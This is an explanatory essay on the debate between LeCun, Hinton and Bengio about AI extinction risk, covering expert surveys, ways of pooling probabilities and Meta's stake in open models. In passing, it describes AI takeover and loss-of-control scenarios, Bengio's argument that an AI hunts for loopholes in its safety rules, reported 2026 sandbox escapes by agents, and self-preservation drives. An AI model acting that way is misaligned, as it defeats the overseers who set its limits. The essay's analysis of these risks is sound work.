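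Bengio replied to LeCun on 2 November, in an interview for Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows". He thought it was dangerous to say such things without strong evidence. He pointed out that LeCun had agreed AI might reach human-level capabilities within a few years to a few decades, a timeline Bengio said he completely agreed with.

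In the same interview, Bengio accepted much of LeCun's political complaint. He called the concentration of power "the number two problem", after existential risk, and said that governments writing rules for AI should listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. Both men feared that a few firms would control AI, but LeCun thought open models were the remedy, while Bengio wanted public oversight.

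Only Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, used religious language in this round. She said that people who called AI an existential threat were promoting a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies used to sell their products. She was a critic of those companies and had little in common with Meta's chief AI scientist apart from comparing these beliefs to religion.

### Equally qualified experts

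Hinton also made an argument that does not depend on how AI works. He wrote on X that LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is minuscule, which means LeCun puts a lot of weight on his own opinion and hardly any on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts.

Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Until they check, neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. Hinton was saying that LeCun had seen two people with the same training and the same prize reach a different answer from his, and had not become any less confident.

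Hinton follows his own advice. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page of the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that he independently puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 percent. He gives the lower and better-known figure of 10 to 20 percent because he also takes account of what other people think. That figure is therefore an estimate of informed opinion, including that of sceptics. On his independent assessment alone, Hinton fits the strict definition of a doomer.

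How far someone should move depends on how they combine the opinions, and Hinton's post left that open. Take three invented estimates of the risk: 0.01 percent, 10 percent and 20 percent. Their plain average is 10 percent. Another common method turns each probability *p* into odds, takes the geometric mean of the three, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$o = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{p_3}{1-p_3}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

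The three sets of odds are about 0.0001, 0.111 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.0141, so the combined probability is 1.4 percent, about a seventh of the plain average. The gap widens if the sceptic becomes more extreme and the other two stay where they are:

| The sceptic's estimate | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 0.3% |
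| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.07% |

The plain average barely changes whether the sceptic says one in ten thousand or one in a hundred million. It is the right method if one of the three experts has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. The geometric mean treats each estimate as a summary of evidence, and conveniently, new evidence shared by all three has the same effect whether it arrives before or after they pool their views. But it gives great influence to anyone who is extremely confident, even without good reason. Replacing the sceptic with someone who is 99.99 percent sure of extinction raises the combined figure to 87 percent.

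The choice of method affects how fair Hinton's complaint is. If the sceptic in the first row listens to the other two and moves from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, he is still giving his own opinion 93 percent of the weight under plain averaging, but only 38 percent under the geometric mean, which is a little more than an equal share. A scientist who put the risk at 1 percent could therefore say that he had taken his colleagues seriously.

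LeCun can't use that defence, because he has never put the risk as high as 1 percent. At the Munk Debate he compared it to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Even by the geometric method, LeCun would have had to start from about 1 in 28 sextillion to reach that figure after giving two colleagues' estimates of 10 and 20 percent the same weight as his own.

LeCun could reasonably deny that Hinton and Bengio are his peers on this question. Being good at training neural networks does not make anyone good at predicting what future machines will do to society, and he says that he has spent years thinking about safe designs while they have not. He could also say that their opinions are not independent. Both men changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same chatbots, and they talk to each other, so if one is mistaken, the other may well have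 made the same mistake.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recalls that critics used to dismiss worries about AI because few experts in modern machine learning shared them, and describes a friend who was persuaded by Hinton's warning in May 2023. The friend had good reason to drop the objection that no real expert was worried. But anyone who worries because Hinton does must explain why LeCun's view doesn't cancel out Hinton's.

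In the appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend reading the arguments on both sides and say that experts disagree because the field is immature. If that is true, it counts against LeCun's assurance that engineers will manage, since engineers can promise reliability only in a mature field. It also counts against Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

### Bengio's written replies

Bengio's 2023 FAQ is a dialogue in which a sceptic raises 22 objections. He wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He returned to the subject in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, after what he described as numerous debates, many with "my friend Yann LeCun". Neither piece addresses LeCun alone, but he has made many of the objections.

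Bengio's general reply, written in 2024, was that people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high and nobody knows how to ensure that a machine smarter than people will behave as its developers intend. LeCun had put the burden of proof on the other side in 2023, when he said that worrying was pointless until somebody had a half-credible design for such a machine. Bengio's argument is stronger, because waiting for the design would leave very little time to make the machine safe. But caution has risks too. The sceptic in the FAQ fears that governments will put everyone under surveillance to prevent extinction, and Bengio agreed that people would need to work hard to avoid that.

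**Where they differ.** The FAQ begins with a poll that breaks the risk into four parts. Readers give a probability for each of these statements, assuming that regulation stays as it is:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
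- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

$$P_A \times \left[1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\right] \times (1-P_D).$$

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, on the assumption that they are independent. Here are two invented sets of answers, the second modelled loosely on LeCun's views:

| | Worried reader | Confident reader |
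|---|---|---|
| A: superhuman AI is affordable | 50% | 50% |
| B: deliberate misuse | 50% | 50% |
| C: dangerous misalignment | 50% | 10% |
| D: defences hold | 80% | 99.9% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 7.5% | 0.03% |

The two readers agree about A and B, but one estimates a risk more than 250 times as high as the other's, almost entirely because of their answers to D. If the worried reader accepted the confident reader's answer to C and changed nothing else, the risk would fall only from 7.5 to 5.5 percent. So good guardrails are not enough to support LeCun's conclusion as long as some people can build or instruct machines badly. He also needs his claim from the Munk Debate that good people's AI will reliably defeat bad people's AI.

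Bengio disputed that claim in 2024, writing that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. He gave biological weapons as an example where attackers might win. An attacker could develop them in secret and release them all at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure. States rarely use such weapons because they can also harm the people who release them, but an AI with the goal of eliminating humanity would not face that risk.

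The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ asks whether anyone could have worked out rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers, much as LeCun asks about turbojets in 1930. Bengio wrote that he used to think exactly like this. He now thought AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage, because ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users. He added that governments can monitor, test and license a technology without knowing the exact form it will take. In 2024 he argued for the regulation that LeCun opposed, citing the US aviation regulator as a body that works from general principles and can adapt to new risks.

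He also conceded LeCun's point that AI still lacked important pieces, but his concern did not depend on LLMs becoming superhuman just by getting bigger. In 2024 he suggested that the missing step was to combine the knowledge and language of GPT-4 with the planning of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He did not know when that would happen, and pointed out that laws and treaties can take decades.

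**Survival and domination.** LeCun argued that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. Bengio gave the usual reply about instrumental convergence, then made the simpler point that somebody might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself. He thought a small minority of people would welcome AI rulers, perhaps because they value intelligence above humanity. LeCun's orangutan example doesn't answer this argument, because the danger doesn't depend on the goal emerging by accident. It does depend on such a person getting hold of a very capable system, which again raises the question of who should have access.

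Bengio's FAQ includes the objection "You just don't build it," which closely resembles LeCun's remark that nobody would deploy a system they could not make safe. Bengio replied that people can be greedy, malicious or mistaken. His example was the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead although scientists had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists had calculated that this was practically impossible, so the example is less damning than it sounds. But it supports Bengio's larger point, because nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligent machine.

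LeCun compares guardrails to laws, which people have long practice in writing. Bengio used the same comparison to argue that guardrails can fail. He imagined giving an AI a goal *G* and a safety rule *S* written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach *G* while respecting every reasonable reading of *S*, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a reading of *S* that lets it reach *G*, as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in the law.

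Suppose a firm tells an AI to cut its tax bill without breaking the law. The AI could cut it by 5 percent by claiming deductions that accountants overlooked. To cut it by 95 percent, it would probably need a scheme that legislators never imagined, and a cleverer AI would be better at finding one. Legislators can close a loophole afterwards, and LeCun expects people to correct a machine's objectives in the same way. Bengio doubted that people would get many such chances with a superintelligence. His argument applies to objective-driven AI as much as to LLMs, because *S* could equally be one of LeCun's guardrails.

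Bengio was least certain about open models. He wrote in 2024 that releasing AI models openly might still do more good than harm, because it lets academics study their safety. He called it a painful question whether sharing knowledge is always good, and asked whether people would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He also objected that once developers release a model openly, they can't fix the weaknesses people later find in it. He thought elected governments, not company chiefs, should decide the limits on open release. LeCun's fear that the largest firms will capture those governments remains a serious reply, and Bengio himself complained that technology lobbyists had weakened legislation in many countries.

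In what is known as Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, however small the chance, because the reward is infinite. Some critics say that worrying about AI relies on the same trick, with extinction in place of hell. Bengio's reply to them is the closest his two pieces come to addressing the religious comparison. He said that the wager depends on tiny probabilities and infinite losses, and that the argument for taking AI risk seriously needs neither. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher had put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent.

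A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, which ordinary decision-making would take seriously. At the asteroid-like figure of 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is 80 lives. Bengio's answer is therefore convincing to anyone who accepts a figure near the survey's, but it can't persuade LeCun, who rejects such a figure. Bengio's argument doesn't require a probability as high as 5 percent, though. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that extinction would be so bad that even a 1 percent chance was "not acceptable".

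### Mothers and guardrails

In August 2025 Hinton argued that people would not be able to keep a superintelligent machine submissive, and should build something like maternal instincts into it. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, because she cares what happens to it. Fortune reported that he also complained that researchers and technology companies were not thinking about where AI would end up.

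LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was basically proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI, with instincts built in as guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails a machine would need. The two men agreed more here than at any time since Hinton left Google. Both thought developers would have to build concern for people into a machine, but neither had shown how to specify it, the gap Byrnes found in LeCun's design.

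Hinton and LeCun still differed about who would be in charge. A mother decides where her baby lives and what it eats, and the baby can't dismiss her if she decides badly. Hinton's proposal could therefore keep everyone alive and still leave people permanently without control, which counts as an existential catastrophe in the wider sense. LeCun's submissive machine would avoid that if it stayed submissive after becoming much cleverer than its owners, but Hinton didn't think it would.

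In May 2026 LeCun appeared on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in an episode billed as explaining why Hinton is wrong. He mainly repeated his argument that LLMs won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also said that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, so he and Hinton disagree less about today's systems than the episode's title suggests. LeCun predicted that the AI industry would recognise the need for a different approach by early 2027. Even if he is right, that would not settle his argument with Bengio, whose concern covers whatever replaces LLMs.

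The two sides interpreted that summer's sandbox escapes differently. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Hinton called the incidents "scary" at a conference in Las Vegas in August, and said that AIs were "doing things people did not intend them to do". LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people asked. Both can be true, because people often don't intend everything a machine might do to fulfill a request. But LeCun blamed the sandboxes, while Hinton saw a sign that people were already losing control. Bengio was still saying in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers", as the headline of CBS News' interview with him put it.

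### The word itself

Hinton and Bengio answered the claims that the danger is remote, that engineers will deal with it, and that the warnings serve big companies. There is no record of either responding to LeCun's use of the word "cult". He had applied it to activists and donors, not to them, and neither seems to have defended those people.

Bengio made a similar but milder criticism of some sceptics in 2024. He wrote that many arguments for not worrying were only the gut feelings of people who "feel certain that there is no danger" and could not give good reasons for it. He also said that only "personal beliefs rather than science" could rule out machines more intelligent than people. He was accusing these sceptics of holding an article of faith, although he didn't use religious language and gave his reasons. LeCun is not a good example of someone who rules out such machines, since he expects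 them to surpass people.

The three also stayed on friendly terms. During the quarrel of autumn 2023, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio. According to VentureBeat, his caption was "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". Ng, whom Hinton had just accused of promoting a conspiracy theory, posted a picture of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

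## Where do other AI experts and Turing laureates stand?

Calling a belief a cult belief implies that a small group holds it and that most informed people find it absurd. Surveys of AI researchers can test this, but not whether the belief is correct.

### What the surveys found

The 5 percent median that Bengio cited comes from a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Her team published the results in January 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 people, and paid those who took part. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) published a larger survey from mid-2024 in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a much smaller group what they knew about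 AI safety and what they believed.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors | 15% | Probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors | 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and students | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

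O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4.3 percent.

The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, so the median answer of 5 percent is an estimate of existential risk, not of extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who received this wording. The mean is higher than the median because some people gave very high figures.

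On this measure, LeCun is much further from the typical researcher than Hinton is. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is two to four times the median. The median is 5 million times as high as the 1 in 100 million implied by LeCun's asteroid comparison.

By contrast, the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to show that extinction is not researchers' main worry. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 9 percent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence.

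But a researcher's top worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could put the risk at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. Nearly as many respondents named existential risk as named mainstream concerns such as bias (4.5 percent), privacy (4.0 percent) or inequality (3.8 percent). Another 4.0 percent named alignment and control. The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' top worry, but it doesn't show that they consider the idea absurd.

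More recent surveys cover other questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these answers are weak evidence of how likely the experts think extinction is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers can favour that for many reasons besides extinction risk, including concern about lost jobs and cyberattacks.

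### Who answers, and what they are asked

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts invited did not take part. If they would all have put the risk at zero, the median for everyone invited would be zero.

Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that the result came from worried people being more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of passion for the subject.

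That check doesn't cover scientists who stay away because they think such surveys are silly. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions of some kind might explain about 10 percent of refusals. Suppose that all of those people would have answered zero, and that everyone else who didn't reply resembles the people who did. The dismissive group is then 10 percent of 85 percent, or 8.5 percent of everyone invited. The median for the whole group falls at the point *q* in the ranking of actual answers where

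$$0.085 + 0.915\,q = 0.5, \qquad q \approx 0.45.$$

The new median is therefore roughly the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5 percent. The median would drop to zero only if about half of those invited thought there was no risk. That is possible, but it would take a far larger boycott than the poll suggests.

Self-selection can badly distort a survey that recruits from an interested crowd. More than two years after the AI researchers were surveyed, attendees at a public Harvard event on AI existential risk answered a slightly reworded version of the same question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times that of the researchers. Apart from the wording and timing, the most obvious difference is that the attendees had chosen to spend their time on the subject.

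The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of its main question about extinction, and the medians were 5 or 10 percent. Answers about timing varied much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating labour or about machines that could do most human jobs. Organisers can also make mistakes when they summarise the answers. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of a panel of AI experts, first said that the average member saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the panel hadn't been asked for that probability, and the organisers corrected the summary.

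O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the 5 percent as a measurement. Grace agrees that the answers are rough guesses, but says they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The cult label depends on something close to that claim, so her survey counts against the label even if its numbers are all wrong.

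### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Field looked for the reasons behind the disagreement and found two loose camps. One regards AI as a tool that people can control, and the other expects it to become an agent they can't control. Among respondents, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

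Many respondents did not know the standard arguments, and about 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

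The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Worry could also be the cause of the familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field ran the survey, and they would be both knowledgeable and worried.

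Field also tested the idea more directly by having participants read a short text. Some read Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, and others read a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed in either group. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's explanation should have had more effect. Ignorance can't explain LeCun's view, since he had argued with Russell about instrumental convergence at length in 2019.

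Many researchers evidently shared LeCun's doubts about LLMs without sharing his confidence that AI would not cause extinction. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

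Academics also have a professional reason to avoid the subject. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. Some now say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Academics' earlier silence about extinction is therefore poor evidence that they had considered the idea and rejected it.

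### Other laureates and leading researchers

Andrew Yao, who won the 2000 Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, sides with Hinton and Bengio. In 2024 he co-authored their paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, which warned that unchecked AI development could end in human extinction.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. When they received it in March 2025, Barto criticised companies for releasing software to millions of people without safeguards. Someone could make this complaint about careless engineering without fearing extinction.

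Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and suggested that people could regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Unlike LeCun, he doesn't expect people to stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves, but he thinks the change could be good. His optimism is unlikely to reassure people who fear a permanent loss of human control.

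In a 2024 paper, David Patterson, who shared the 2017 award for work on computer processors, and other computer scientists sought a middle way between leaving AI developers alone and overregulating them. That policy position is compatible with a wide range of views about extinction. The Next Web reported that Judea Pearl, the 2011 laureate, signed the November 2026 statement that called Anthropic unsafe. Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic of the extinction scenario, also signed, and other signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress. Signing the statement therefore shows distrust of one company but doesn't show that a signer believes in extinction risk.

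People who worry about losing control of AI are hardly a fringe of the profession, even if LeCun thinks they are wrong. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement doesn't mention extinction. Two months later, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

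### Sceptics outside the large companies

Several prominent critics who reject the extinction scenario don't work at a large AI company, so a salary from one can't explain why they agree with LeCun. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that such critics have mostly argued in interviews and opinion pieces, and few have set out their case in academic work. The researchers try to present the critics' arguments in their strongest form before assessing them, although one co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

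Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies those harms, has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Critics also say it attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it had caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern about extinction.

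Even if the distraction is real, it doesn't make extinction less likely, since one genuine danger can draw attention away from another. Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate, went further than the distraction argument, telling *El País* in 2024 that she expected a superintelligent system to care about human values.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's low opinion of LLMs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. He has long considered extinction very unlikely, but he finds lesser catastrophes much more plausible because companies are giving unreliable systems to enormous numbers of people. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and that May he urged the US Senate to require safety reviews before release, the kind of rule that LeCun regarded as regulatory capture.

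Pinker (2026), a psychologist at Harvard, separates AI safety from AI doom in the subtitle of his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The essay opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. The general danger doesn't depend on the details of this story, which is easy to doubt because each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

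Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is not the same as a desire for power. LeCun and Zador made the same argument a year later, so Pinker wasn't repeating a Meta executive's opinion. But Russell's example of the coffee robot is as much a problem for Pinker as for LeCun, because the robot disables its human without desiring power.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, science writer Philip Ball acknowledges growing public unease about the speed of AI and its effects on people's lives, but he thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In his account, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. When two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction in September 2026, the public assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

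Ball's examples don't fit this explanation very well. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings. Neither man worked for an AI company, so the industry didn't invent the story, though it may have amplified it. Ball is more convincing when he refuses to defer to people just because they build AI, a rule that applies to LeCun as much as to Hinton.

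## Did working for Meta shape what LeCun said?

When LeCun compared the fear of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult", he worked for a company with a commercial interest in governments ignoring that fear. Meta was giving its language models away while its main rivals sold access to theirs, and a licensing system intended to prevent an AI catastrophe could have forced Meta to stop.

### What Meta stood to lose

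If a company keeps a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) on its own servers, it can see how customers use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private.

In February 2023 Meta released an LLM called LLaMA to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On 6 June the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should have known this would happen. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money. They also pointed out that LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had called open models key to the company's commercial success (U.S. Senate, 2023).

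The senators were worried about fraud, malware and harassment, and didn't mention extinction. They agreed with LeCun that open models could help keep a few corporations from dominating AI. But the letter came a week after the *Statement on AI Risk*, and three weeks after Altman had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

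A licence is useful to regulators mainly because they can revoke it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers when a regulator tells it to, but nobody can recall copies from thousands of private computers. A government might tolerate that if the worst outcome is fraud, but probably not if it is extinction.

LeCun told TIME that the benefits of open models were worth some misuse, as they had been with the printing press, but he acknowledged that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". His case for open release therefore depended on the risk of extinction being negligible.

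Meta could hope to profit from releasing its models openly without charging for them. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* compared this possible strategy to Google's with Android, the free operating system on most of the world's smartphones. If developers everywhere built products on Meta's models, Meta could sell them other services and benefit from having set the standard.

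### Who persuaded whom?

LeCun may also have influenced Meta. After ChatGPT came out, Zuckerberg told him to develop a language model for the company, and LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open source and free, according to Futurism's account of his *Financial Times* interview. In his VivaTech talk, LeCun recalled that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release the next version, Llama 2, openly, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for it. In LeCun's telling, Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Meta released it in July 2023, about six weeks after the senators' letter.

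If this is accurate, LeCun was defending a policy he had helped create. But he is the source of both stories, and they aren't entirely consistent. Weekly debates about Llama 2 suggest that Zuckerberg had not considered LeCun's condition binding.

LeCun and Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in 2019, more than three years before Meta had a LLaMA model, so the company's open-weights strategy can't be the source of his opinion. He had worked there since 2013, though, and the job might still have influenced him in other ways.

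LeCun told TIME, "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent." He brought up his employer unprompted, when asked whether being right about neural networks after years of ridicule made him surer of his other controversial opinions. He added that the job let him see "how sausages are made", and that the motives he saw were not the ones outsiders suspected. He was mainly answering people who say that nobody can work at Meta and be ethical, so he was not admitting that the company had shaped his views on extinction risk in particular. But his defence does not rule out bias, because colleagues can all mean well and still find it easier to believe whatever lets the company carry on.

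### The charge that fear pays

LeCun thought the other side had the more serious conflict of interest. In his post of 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, he told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. He warned that if those people succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". Ng made a similar accusation that week, and Hinton replied that his own resignation didn't fit the theory.

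LeCun repeated the charge two years later, when he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta. Anthropic had described a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models.

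He was right that a complicated certification process would benefit the big AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through one, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. But the big companies would have this advantage even if their warnings were sincere and correct. Large drug companies also cope with safety trials better than small ones do, and that doesn't make the trials a scheme to shut out competitors.

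Wei, Ezell and colleagues examined the accusation more systematically in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They define regulatory capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, a company can capture its regulator by lobbying successfully for harmfully weak rules, as well as for strict rules that keep out competitors. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry would get rules that were too weak, or none, and most did not think that capture had already happened in the United States. One of their examples was industry's push for a broad open-source exemption from the European Union's AI Act, which would have suited Meta well.

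Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, citing LeCun as an example, along with testimony by Altman. Their seventeen interviews show that LeCun was describing only the kind of lobbying that would hurt his employer, though they can't show how common each kind is.

His charge has since become harder to apply to all three companies whose chiefs he accused. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter against restricting open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI were therefore on LeCun's side, at least publicly. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely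 island* (2026) notes that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depended on.

Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

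That is not a ban, so LeCun exaggerates in saying that Anthropic wants to make open source illegal. But the same test could be much harder for an open model to pass. If testers find that a closed model will help someone make a virus, its developer can add a filter on the server. The developer of an open model has to build in a safeguard that survives tampering by users, and Amodei himself wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to such models. LeCun has good reason to expect that a neutral-sounding rule would keep some open models off the market, though whether it should depends on how dangerous the models are.

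### After Meta

The simplest suspicion is that LeCun dismissed extinction risk because Meta wanted him to. His departure in late 2025 is a rough test of this, since he should have become less dismissive after he left if the suspicion were right.

LeCun felt free to embarrass Meta. As he was leaving, he admitted that Meta's published Llama 4 benchmark results were misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If he had privately been worried about extinction, he could have said so then. Instead, he dismissed the fuss about Mythos, a model Anthropic was reportedly withholding because of its hacking ability, as "BS from self-delusion" in a post that Business Today (2026) quotes. In Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 reported.

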